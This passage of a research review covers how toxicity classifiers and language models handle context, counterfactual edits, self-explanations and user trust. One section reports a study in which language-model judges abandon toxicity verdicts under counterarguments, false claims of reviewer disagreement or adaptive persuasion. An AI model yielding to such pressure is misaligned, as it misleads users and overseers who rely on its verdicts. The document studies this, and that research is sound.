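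Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained a range of classifiers. They found no evidence that access to the previous comment improved the classifiers. Few labels depended on that comment, so the classifiers had little to learn from it.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. "Keep the hell out" looks toxic until the reader learns that the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". The share of raters who called a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of the comments, but the yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%. The two groups of raters differed in size, so some of their shares could never match exactly. On the news sites, context usually lowered the share, whereas on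 Wikipedia it more often made a comment seem toxic.

Xenos and colleagues also tested Perspective with and without the previous comment attached. Attaching it brought the scores closer to the raters' judgements only for comments whose share had changed by at least 20 percentage points, and even for these the errors remained large. Perspective had been trained on comments that raters judged in isolation. A separate model, given only the comment, predicted fairly well whether context would change the rating (AUROC 80%). A platform could use such a model to decide which comments need context.

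Language models can use the previous comment, but they do not necessarily use it as people do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared seven language models with crowd labels on news comments, using up to 1.25 million comments per model. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

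Haiku's errors grew with depth in a thread because deeper replies address somebody more often. Among replies, its toxicity rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more per level of depth than the crowd's did. This excess grew to 1.59 points when Haiku was shown the previous comment, even though that comment could have revealed that "you" was merely part of a reply. By contrast, human raters who saw the previous comment called 1.2% of about 9,900 replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. The two groups were different people, so context may not account for the whole drop.

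Yue and Vance checked the cause by editing the comments. When they rewrote "you" in the third person in harmless replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flags fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. When they changed "they" to "you" in other harmless comments at the same depth, its flags rose from 9.8% to 14.6%. When the previous comment was also shown, rewriting both comments removed only 25% of the excess, compared with 67% in the main test, which left the previous comment out. Much of what the model responded to in an exchange of replies is therefore still unidentified. A backstory with dialogue could trigger the same response, so a developer should also test a version in reported speech before concluding that the quarrel in the story raised the score.

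### Generated background as input

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, the source of the "groyper" example, tests generated context as an aid to classification. The study uses 21,480 tweets from accounts of known hate groups, many of which are hateful only by implication. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote background for each tweet, and the researchers trained a classifier to label the tweets as hateful or not. They compared four ways of adding the background:

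| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 |
| Background appended to the tweet | 0.73 |
| Tweet and background converted to numbers separately, then joined | 0.75 |
| Background merged with the tweet inside the encoder | 0.71 |
| Tweet rewritten by the language model to include the background | 0.71 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The background averaged 78 tokens and the tweets 17, which may be why the background helped most when the classifier received the two separately. But this version also missed 158 hateful tweets and flagged 187 harmless ones that the classifier without background had labeled correctly. Many of the missed tweets were short and openly hateful, such as "Yes kill all Christians". The long, factual background apparently made the whole input look descriptive.

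The comparison needs a classifier that received only the background, but does not include one. On a second dataset, of memes that might be misogynous, the classifier improved from 0.79 to 0.85 with the background, while Gemini's own predictions scored 0.86. Gemini's prompt asked for background related to hate speech, so the classifier may simply have picked up Gemini's verdict from the text. That would be the likely explanation if a classifier given only the background also scored about 0.85.

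The researchers also trained a new classifier for each type of input. An improvement with generated context shows that a classifier can learn to use it, but does not explain the decisions of a classifier that never received it. Platforms that add backstories to an existing system usually have the second kind of classifier.

### Edits that change the label

Generated contexts leave open what in the original text produced its score. Minimal-edit counterfactuals address that question more directly, because they change the text itself. For a text x and a classifier f, the ideal counterfactual x′ is:

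x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures distance, for example by the number of changed words, so x′ is the closest text with a different label. No one can search all possible texts, so every method approximates the search.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output, to estimate which word swaps would move the score most. It then tries combinations of swaps until the label changes. CLOSS works similarly but considers only words to which a language model assigns a high probability in that position. Polyjuice is a language model trained on pairs of original and altered sentences, and it writes an altered version without using the classifier. FIZLE prompts a general language model,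 here GPT-4, for a small edit that reverses the label. In FIZLE's guided version, the model first names the important words and then edits only some of them.

The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. It labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and decided whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. The table shows how often each method changed the label on 1,000 examples of each task. Perplexity measures how improbable the new text is according to a language model's predictions, so lower values mean more natural text.

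| Method | Reviews: label changed | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: label changed | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The three methods that have a language model write the whole text produced the most natural sentences but often failed to change the label. FIZLE did well on reviews, where replacing "loved" with "hated" changes the label given by almost any competent classifier. On questions it failed more than half the time, and it did worse when GPT-4 named the important words first. Evidently, the words GPT-4 considers important are not always the ones that matter to the classifier. Backstories carry the same risk, since a language model writes them without access to the classifier.

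HotFlip and CLOSS have an advantage because they check the classifier's response as they search. A developer could do the same by generating ten backstories and keeping those that change the label. But this would also favour stories that outweigh the text, so the selection should use all four inputs.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, tried to keep the natural text that language models produce while basing the edits on a classifier. When the language model Llama3-8B chose the important words in news articles, its list included words absent from the article in 64.5% of cases. Their method takes the important words from a BERT classifier instead. It also gives the language model examples of successful edits, after checking that each one changed BERT's label. With Qwen2.5-72B on news topics, the success rate rose from 21.5% for FIZLE to between 39% and 77%, depending on how they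 identified the important words. The method is a better way to write counterfactuals, but the results are not clear evidence about either model's reasons, because the important words came from BERT while success was measured on the language model's own labels.

An explanation can also look reasonable without depending on the classifier. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined a method that measures a word's importance by replacing it with words that BERT suggests and averaging the change in the classifier's score. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.98, so the method mostly replaces the word with itself and gives it almost no importance. Pham and colleagues replaced part of the classifier's weights with random numbers three times, and the importance of such words stayed near zero each time.

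The same check can be applied to backstories. If a language model writes one story per label without receiving the classifier's output, the stories will be the same for a good classifier, a bad one and one with random weights. Only the scores shown beside these stories contain information about the classifier.

### Models that explain their own decisions

A language model used as a classifier can also write the counterfactual. This would be a convenient source of explanations if models could predict their own behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tasks had so few possible inputs that the researchers could get a prediction for every one and find the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

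Mayne and colleagues asked each model to alter a case so that its own prediction would change, then submitted the altered case in a new session so that the earlier answer could not influence the result. On the income task, the prediction changed in 97% of cases on average, but the edits were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on house prices it overshot the smallest sufficient change by 42% of the full range of the data. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it often used the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36% because most edits were too small.

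Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. For one model, 91% of the unsuccessful edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the more capable models in the group had no clear advantage.

A generated context can include more facts than are needed to change the label. A story in which the writer has threatened the recipient for months, belongs to a hate group and is replying to a post about an ethnic group may well change a message's label to toxic, but it doesn't show which fact mattered. A contextual counterfactual leaves the text unchanged, so the context should be minimal. A developer can remove one fact at a time and keep the shortest context that still changes the label.

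Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models are much better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. They tested ten models from two families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and textual inference. On reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for the Qwen models. Larger models also edited more of the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

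Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness by the success rate, which is how often an edit changes the label. This is a generous measure, because replacing every negative word in a review with a positive one would change nearly any classifier's label, whether or not the model had identified its own reasons. When a model had to name the important words before editing, its edits usually matched the human evidence better but did not consistently change the label more often. For the largest Qwen model on reviews, this prompt raised the match with human evidence from 0.54 to 0.60 but lowered the success rate, and therefore faithfulness by the researchers' own measure, from 94% to 83%.

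Counterfactuals may still help a model identify the word that most influenced its label. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked models to name that word, masked it, and had the model fill the gap to reverse the sentiment. On film reviews, GPT-4o could do this for 62% of the words it named directly and 69% of those it named after comparing the review with a counterfactual. There was no difference on short product reviews, and a seven-point gap is weak evidence with only 100 reviews per dataset.

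Written reasons about toxicity raise a further problem, because a model may not stand by them. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models with up to 70 billion parameters whether a text was toxic and why. They then asked whether the list of reasons was complete. If the verdict was "toxic", they presented each reason alone and asked whether it was sufficient. If it was "not toxic", they removed each reason in turn and asked whether the remaining ones needed any addition. The score for the sufficiency of a reason is:

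sufficiency = w · C · (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model labels the reason sufficient, 0.5 if it labels it doubtful and 0.1 if it labels it insufficient. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from the word probabilities, and I is larger when the model adds different reasons with high confidence. An answer of "sufficient" with a confidence of 0.9 and no added reasons scores 0.9. If the answer is "insufficient" instead, the score is 0.09.

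The models' first explanations seemed plausible, but the models generally did poorly at upholding their own reasons across five datasets. This may be partly the fault of the standard, because Mothilal and colleagues assume that any single reason for toxicity should be enough, when reasons often work only together. For example, the fact that a message replies to a post about an ethnic group is a reason to call it toxic only if the message is also contemptuous. A context that passes the four-part test can't be sufficient, because the test requires that the context alone not produce the label. Consistency is also different from faithfulness, since a model could give the same wrong reason every time.

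### Arguments for the opposite verdict

A story written for a label can work like an argument for that label. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) measures how easily language models change their verdicts when challenged. It covers nine models and 14 judging tasks, including deciding whether a text is toxic, safe or written by AI. After giving a verdict, the model received one of several challenges, such as an expression of doubt, a generated argument for the opposite verdict, or a false claim that three reviewers disagreed.

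A single counterargument reversed 19% of yes-or-no verdicts. On a five-point scale, it moved 6% of verdicts by two points or more. The false claim about reviewers had a larger effect (32% and 22%), although it contained no information about the text. When another language model adapted its arguments over ten turns, the models changed 69% of their yes-or-no verdicts about toxicity. In tests that added no pressure, including presenting the same two opposing arguments in both orders, only 2–9% of verdicts changed on average.

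The study also reports that 56–63% of verdict changes under scripted challenges, and 70% under adaptive persuasion, were away from the correct label. It concludes that pressure usually corrupts verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, however, these percentages depend on how often the models were right at the start. If a model is right about 80% of the texts and changes its verdicts at random, 80% of the changes will be for the worse. A figure of 60% could therefore mean that wrong verdicts were easier to change than right ones. The figures do show that a change of verdict is poor evidence that the new argument was good.

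The texts were deliberately difficult, which inflates the rates under scripted challenges. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, those rates were 5 to 13 points lower. The study also has no human comparison. The less the nine models initially agreed about a text, the more likely their verdicts were to change later (average rank correlation of 0.59 in absolute value), which is directly useful for expressing uncertainty. Polling several models takes less work than arguing with one and requires no invented stories.

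It is sensible for a model to change its label because of a relevant fact, but not because a message is forcefully worded in favor of a label. A backstory can contain both, so a developer can compare the full story with a neutral statement of its central fact ("This message replied to a post about an ethnic group") and with an equally emotional story that lacks the fact. If only the emotional versions change the label, the fact is not the reason for the change.

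### What a backstory must pass

A backstory that readers find plausible can be called an explanation of the text. To present it as an explanation of the classifier, a developer needs further evidence:

- The classifier that made the decision must give a different label, or a clearly different score, when it receives the text with the story in a new session.
- The story must not produce that label alone or with unrelated messages.
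- A story of similar length and tone for another label must lead to a different result.
- The effect must remain when the developer reduces the story to its central fact, and disappear when the developer removes that fact.

A developer should run these checks on a sample of real texts and report how many stories pass, since one example may be luck. A story that passes supports a statement about what the classifier would do with more context, such as "Given that this message replied to a post about an ethnic group, the classifier's score would be 0.90." This statement is true and may be useful, but it does not explain the classifier's score for the message alone.

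To test whether a proposed reason explains the classifier's score, the developer has to edit the message. Suppose the classifier scores "You people never change" at 0.70, and the proposed reason is that the words suggest hostility towards an ethnic group. "You two never change" rules out an ethnic group. If it scores 0.20, the result is consistent with the proposed reason, but the classifier may also be responding to the phrase "you people" wherever it occurs. "Are you people hungry?" contains the phrase without the hostility. If this also scores 0.70, the phrase is the better explanation, and the developer should present the generated context about an ethnic group only as a possible reading of the message.

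## Controlled experiments with users shown several readings or a confidence level

No published experiment appears to have shown generated backstories to people alongside a classifier's decision and measured what those people then decided. Schäfer and Klinger, who proposed this use, tested readers and a language model only separately. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examines what language models write about ambiguous social situations and reports that they repeatedly settle on an interpretation too early. It covers only the models' answers. Future work would need to test whether such narratives change users' beliefs about other people's intentions or make users more confident in uncertain judgements.

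The most closely related experiments gave people an argument for one or two labels, several interpretations of a poem, real phrases containing a puzzling word, or a statement of the system's confidence. Such help can lead people to decide correctly more often, to better tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, or to feel more satisfied. Often one of these improves without the others.

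For a task with two labels, suppose that a system is right in a share a of cases, and that users accept a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones. W measures overreliance. Users who reject an answer choose the other label, so their accuracy is:

accuracy = a · R + (1 − a) · (1 − W)

The difference between the share of right labels users accept (R) and the share of wrong labels they accept (W) measures how well they tell the two apart. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time, and moderators accept 90% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 82.5%. An explanation that lowers both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points reduces overreliance, but also reduces accuracy to 75.5%. One that raises both rates by 10 points increases accuracy to 89.5%, but also increases overreliance. Both explanations change how much the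 moderators trust the classifier, but R − W stays at 30 points, so the moderators are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

### Explanations that support one label

The XAIstories surveys measured how well people understood a model and whether they agreed with it, but not whether their decisions were correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness with 320 participants. Each saw a table of facts about a person and GPT-4o's prediction of either that person's income bracket or whether they would pass a class. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

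Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if reliance on right and wrong predictions each rose by five percentage points, accuracy would rise by only two, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

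Extreme persuasion slowed participants down but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language unconvincing. About 30% of participants in the groups with no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Concrete examples may be more persuasive than prose. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) had 1,200 people sort photographs of wild bees into three similar species. A model helped with 10 of the 30 photographs, and the type of help differed between six groups. The table shows how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong.

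| What people saw | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Label alone | 47% |
| Label and confidence | 52% |
| Label, confidence and visual features marked as relevant or not (two methods) | 48% and 45% |
| Label, confidence and three similar photographs (two methods) | 63% and 69% |

Accuracy was similar in all six groups and higher than without the model. The similar photographs came from the model's training data, and when the model was wrong, they supported the wrong species. A backstory written only for the classifier's label similarly supports that label even when it is wrong, because it gives the user a vivid case in which the label fits.

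### Arguments for more than one label

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether showing people arguments for both labels makes them think more carefully. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The system was about as accurate as the workers, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

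One group worked alone, and another saw the system's answer with its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of the top answer or of the top two answers. An adaptive version explained the second answer only when confidence was low. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases that favoured a label. Those for the logic questions were short arguments that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

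On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when shown the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation of the top answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks, and explaining two answers was no better than explaining one.

Explaining only the top answer tended to help users when the system was right. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered users' accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on book reviews without help, so the explanations may have rarely misled them.

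The adaptive version made readers agree less with the system's uncertain answers but did not improve overall accuracy. For each type of review, the second explanation appeared with the 25 least confident of the 50 answers. These included seven of the system's eight mistakes and 18 correct answers, so readers still had to work out which seven to reject.

People still liked the adaptive version, at least when a researcher had picked the highlighted phrases. On beer reviews, 70% called the system's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. Judging the feature by these ratings alone would have been misleading, because it did not improve users' decisions.

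The lack of benefit may not extend to ambiguous texts. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews so that every answer would be clearly right or wrong, which left little to say for the other label. There is a good case for both labels when the text is ambiguous, as with "You people never change".

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared a language model's explanations with a search engine as aids for 80 crowd workers checking factual claims. Workers were faster with the explanations and about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing arguments both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but did not make workers significantly more accurate than the search engine did. Adding the explanations to search results did not help either.

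For a moderator, the conversation around a message serves the same purpose as the search results. If these findings carry over to moderation, a pair of stories will add little when the moderator can open the thread.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a similar experiment on hotel reviews, some of them deceptive. Participants judged 20 reviews with a model's suggestion, which came with no explanation, a single explanation, or dissenting explanations, which include an argument against the suggestion. Another group judged the reviews without suggestions.

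People who saw the model's suggestions with no explanation or only one tended to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Dissenting explanations reduced agreement to about the level of the group that never saw the suggestions, while accuracy stayed the same. Overreliance fell, but people apparently no longer gained much from the model, which is a loss only if the model is more accurate than its users.

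People may also largely ignore the arguments and follow the score. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, had people check uncertain decisions, in which the classifier's highest score was below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted label, the scores, and up to three words or phrases for the label and up to three against it, but not the text itself. They gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and lost 1 for a confident wrong one, while unconfident answers gained or lost half a point.

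The researchers used 100 product reviews, half of them misclassified, and nine ways of choosing the words. Average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 when the classifier was right and from −0.55 to −0.40 when it was wrong. People mostly agreed with the classifier in both cases. Two of the nine methods picked words or phrases at random, and even the best method did not score significantly higher overall than those two.

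One method listed "comfortably" as evidence that a review of a kitchen utensil was positive, but the reviewer had complained that the handles did not fit comfortably in the hand. Evidence for both labels is of little use if readers cannot see how the words were used.

Sometimes, however, a quoted phrase revealed the classifier's mistake. One classifier labelled the abstract of a computer science paper as physics and included "derive policy gradients" among its evidence. The participant recognised the field from the quoted phrases and confidently chose computer science, although the classifier had given that label a score of only 0.07. The phrases were useful because they came from the text and the participant knew what they meant.

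### Several interpretations of the same text

A poem can have several reasonable interpretations at once, which makes them more like backstories than arguments about a factual claim. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to read poems with zero, one or three interpretations written by GPT-4o. Each person read three poems, identified stylistic features and explained their effects. The group with three interpretations saw one from the start and had to click to see the others.

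Trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Readers rated their enjoyment and their ability to interpret the poem (self-efficacy) from 1 to 7. In the table, the enjoyment and self-efficacy ratings for everyone shown three interpretations are weighted averages of the three rows below that group's row.

| Group | Quality of explanation | Enjoyment | Self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretation | 1.65 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
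| One interpretation | 2.52 | 5.91 | 5.92 |
| Three available, whole group | 2.25 | 5.36 | 5.33 |
| Three available, reader viewed one | 1.91 | 5.48 | 5.53 |
| Three available, reader viewed two | 2.62 | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Three available, reader viewed all | 2.46 | 5.28 | 5.20 |

Only the comparisons between the top three rows are randomised. One interpretation improved the explanations, enjoyment and self-efficacy. Having three available also improved the explanations, but enjoyment and self-efficacy did not differ significantly from those of readers with no interpretation. However, readers who had taken a college humanities course had significantly lower self-efficacy with three interpretations than with none. Offering three interpretations instead of one lowered both enjoyment and self-efficacy, and the confidence intervals do not overlap for either rating.

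The bottom three rows depend on the readers' own choices. Those who viewed two or three interpretations enjoyed the poems less and felt less able to interpret them than those who viewed one. Reading more interpretations may have discouraged them, and one participant called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than". But readers who already felt lost may have been more likely to look for further help. The randomised comparison shows that having three interpretations available had an effect, not that reading all three did.

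In about 15% of cases with AI help, the participant's explanation of the poem was identical to the AI's text. These explanations scored well, but they don't show that the participant understood the poem any better.

The loss of enjoyment matters less for moderation than for a poetry app, because moderators don't read messages for pleasure. Lower self-efficacy is harder to assess because it could be healthy caution about an ambiguous message or needless doubt about a clear one, and there is no way to tell which from a task without wrong answers. The click data are more directly relevant because they suggest that a backstory behind a button may go unread. In 42% of cases, readers looked only at the interpretation that was already visible.

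Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, come closer to displaying contexts with weights. They studied words whose effect on a classifier is hard to guess. "Problems", for example, predicts a positive product review, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". Three hundred people judged whether such words indicated positive or negative reviews and listed situations in which someone might use them that way.

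The study had six groups of 50 participants. One group had no help. Another saw a pie chart of the label distribution, meaning how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. A third saw up to five common phrases for each label, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". A fourth saw 25 full reviews for each label. The fifth saw the pie chart and the phrases, and the sixth saw the pie chart and the reviews.

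Without help, people were right half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart alone significantly improved judgements, but people who saw it did not find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without help did. Adding phrases or reviews to the pie chart improved both the judgements and these ratings. The phrases also helped people list valid situations, which the pie chart alone did not. No group became significantly more confident in its judgements.

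People who saw only phrases or only reviews were less likely to choose "very negative" or "very positive", the two ends of the scale. Qu and colleagues suggest that this was because participants saw about the same amount of material for each label. Showing one backstory per label without weights would likely have a similar effect, because readers may take two stories of equal length to mean equal odds, even when one situation is far more common.

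These results are encouraging for contexts shown with weights, but the task was easier than judging a message. The pie chart nearly revealed the answer, because the classifier had learned from the same reviews. The phrases were also real, and their frequencies were counted from what customers had written. Users would have less reason to trust situations and weights that a language model had invented.

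### Confidence figures and expressions of doubt

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict income categories with the help of a model. Users followed confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, but seeing the confidence figure did not make their decisions more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. According to Bansal and colleagues, people in that experiment were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own.

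Poelitz and colleagues tested how people respond to doubt expressed in words. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses and places it. The person knows the target pattern but cannot see the board. The 210 participants took that person's point of view, rated how likely GPT-4.1 was to have placed the right piece, and chose whether to accept the move. GPT-4.1 had placed the right piece about 36% of the time.

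Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the same moves. The column for right decisions shows the result of applying the accuracy formula to the acceptance rates, counting any response other than acceptance as a rejection. The last column shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the interaction was smooth.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right decisions | Smooth interaction |
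|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% | 4.08 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% | 3.38 |
| Description, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% | 3.29 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% | 3.00 |
| Description, with doubt added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% | 3.33 |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves about equally often. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Expressing doubt about wrong moves helped further, and people then decided about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to choose which moves to express doubt about, which no working system can do.

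The version that relied on the model's own uncertainty was much worse. It added doubt to 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% expected from flagging moves at random. Participants accepted 49% of the right moves that carried doubt, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description. Both versions with added doubt made the AI sound equally unsure, so the worse result came from which moves carried the doubt rather than from how it was worded.

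Because so many moves were wrong, someone who rejected every move would have made the right decision 64% of the time. Classifiers in use are usually more accurate than that AI, and badly placed doubt does more harm when the AI is more accurate. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right 80% of the time, people would make the right decision 68% of the time with the original message and only 58% with doubt based on the model's uncertainty.

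Participants rated the interaction smoothest with the original message, which led to the worst decisions, and least smooth with the visible board, which led to the best. A designer who optimised for smoothness would choose the wrong version. The low ratings do not necessarily mean that people disliked the extra information. They may have given low ratings because they noticed that most of the moves were wrong.

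In separate tests of three models, vague instructions made the models both less accurate and more uncertain, but adding similar-looking pieces to the board caused many more errors while hardly changing their uncertainty. A model often switched its top choice to one of the similar pieces and stayed about as confident as before, instead of dividing its confidence among them. Similarly, a system that shows backstories only when the classifier is uncertain could show none for a message with two strong readings if the classifier is confident in one of them.

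A written explanation can also express confidence through its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People tended to overestimate how accurate the model was. When the researchers prompted the model for explanations worded to match its measured confidence, people's confidence became a better guide to whether the answer was right. The paper also notes that people prefer long, detailed explanations, and that training on such preferences makes models more likely to produce them. Training models to satisfy users can therefore make users' trust less accurate.

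In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, but the explanations evidently increased people's sense of understanding the model much more than their ability to predict it.

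### When the explanation adds invented facts

In experiments with tables, photographs and reviews, users relied more on wrong answers when they saw material supporting only one label, so showing only a backstory for the classifier's label will probably have the same effect. A backstory for the opposite label should make users less likely to accept wrong labels, but it may also make them less likely to accept right ones. Users' preferences are unlikely to be a reliable guide to which display leads to better decisions.

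The effects may be quite different in size, because arguments and backstories give readers different things to check. An argument cites the text, so a careful reader can notice if a highlighted phrase comes from a complaint, or if "derive policy gradients" is cited as evidence for physics. Nothing in "You people never change" can contradict a story about a reunion, since the language model wrote the story to fit the message. Readers may therefore find it harder to reject a misleading backstory than a bad argument. Telling them that the story is invented might protect them, but none of these experiments tested this.

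A good pair of backstories may also help users by showing which fact is missing, so that they can look it up. Most of these experiments could not measure this benefit because participants had to decide from what was on the screen. The puzzle experiment, however, let participants ask the AI to explain or verify its move, or give it a more specific instruction. They did so for 17% of moves with the original message, 19% with a precise description, and 29% with either version of added doubt. Expressed doubt prompted people to seek or supply information even when the doubt was badly placed, which is useful unless checking takes enough effort to be a burden.

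A direct test would need real messages whose threads establish the correct label. Participants would first see each message with the classifier's label and score, but without its thread. Randomly chosen groups would also see an argument that cites the message, a backstory for the classifier's label, or backstories for both labels with their weights. Everyone could open the thread, which would take a little time. The researchers would record whether participants opened it, how often they accepted right and wrong labels, and how they rated the display.

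Such an experiment would need about 385 judgements of wrongly labelled messages per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50%, assuming the judgements are independent. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the messages are an ordinary sample, that means about 1,900 judgements per group, and more if each participant judges many messages. Including extra misclassified messages would reduce the number, but participants who notice frequent mistakes may become more suspicious of the classifier than moderators normally are.

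## Studies of moderators and annotators who were given generated explanations

Content moderators and annotators are the people most likely to see generated contexts in practice. In studies, researchers have given them related kinds of text, such as the stereotype a post implies, reasons for a label, background facts, and predicted reactions from readers. Only one of these studies asked a language model for the context of a post, and none showed several generated contexts beside a classifier's decision.

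### Crowd workers

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a short explanation of a post's implied prejudice helps moderators. For example, one post tells somebody to let one of the boys carry a load because it is "too heavy for you". It contains no rude words, so a moderator in a hurry may let it pass. The explanation names women as the targeted group and states that the post implies they are physically weak. For a harmless post that looks toxic, the explanation gives a reason to allow it, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

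Each of 454 crowd workers judged the same 30 posts, choosing one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic (hard toxic), and ten were harmless but looked toxic (hard non-toxic). The researchers randomly assigned the workers to four groups. The table shows how often each group chose the right action.

| Explanation | Hard toxic | Hard non-toxic | Easy | All posts |
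|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Full, by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Full, by experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

On hard toxic posts, the experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. But GPT-3.5's explanations also lowered accuracy on hard non-toxic posts by 2.1 points, so they brought no overall gain. Both of GPT-3.5's effects are small and could be due to chance, given about 113 workers per group and ten posts of each kind.

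GPT-3.5 did poorly largely because it explained only 60% of the hard toxic posts correctly. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 called this a joke about two unrelated websites and missed the insinuation that people there marry their relatives. Workers chose the right action 55.4% of the time without an explanation, 39.8% with one from GPT-3.5 and 60.0% with one from the experts. In both groups with full explanations, about 78% of workers agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, despite the difference in quality.

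Better models alone will not make this kind of explanation sufficient. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and GPT-4 already got 80% of the hard toxic posts right, but workers who read the experts' explanations, which were all correct, still chose the wrong action a third of the time.

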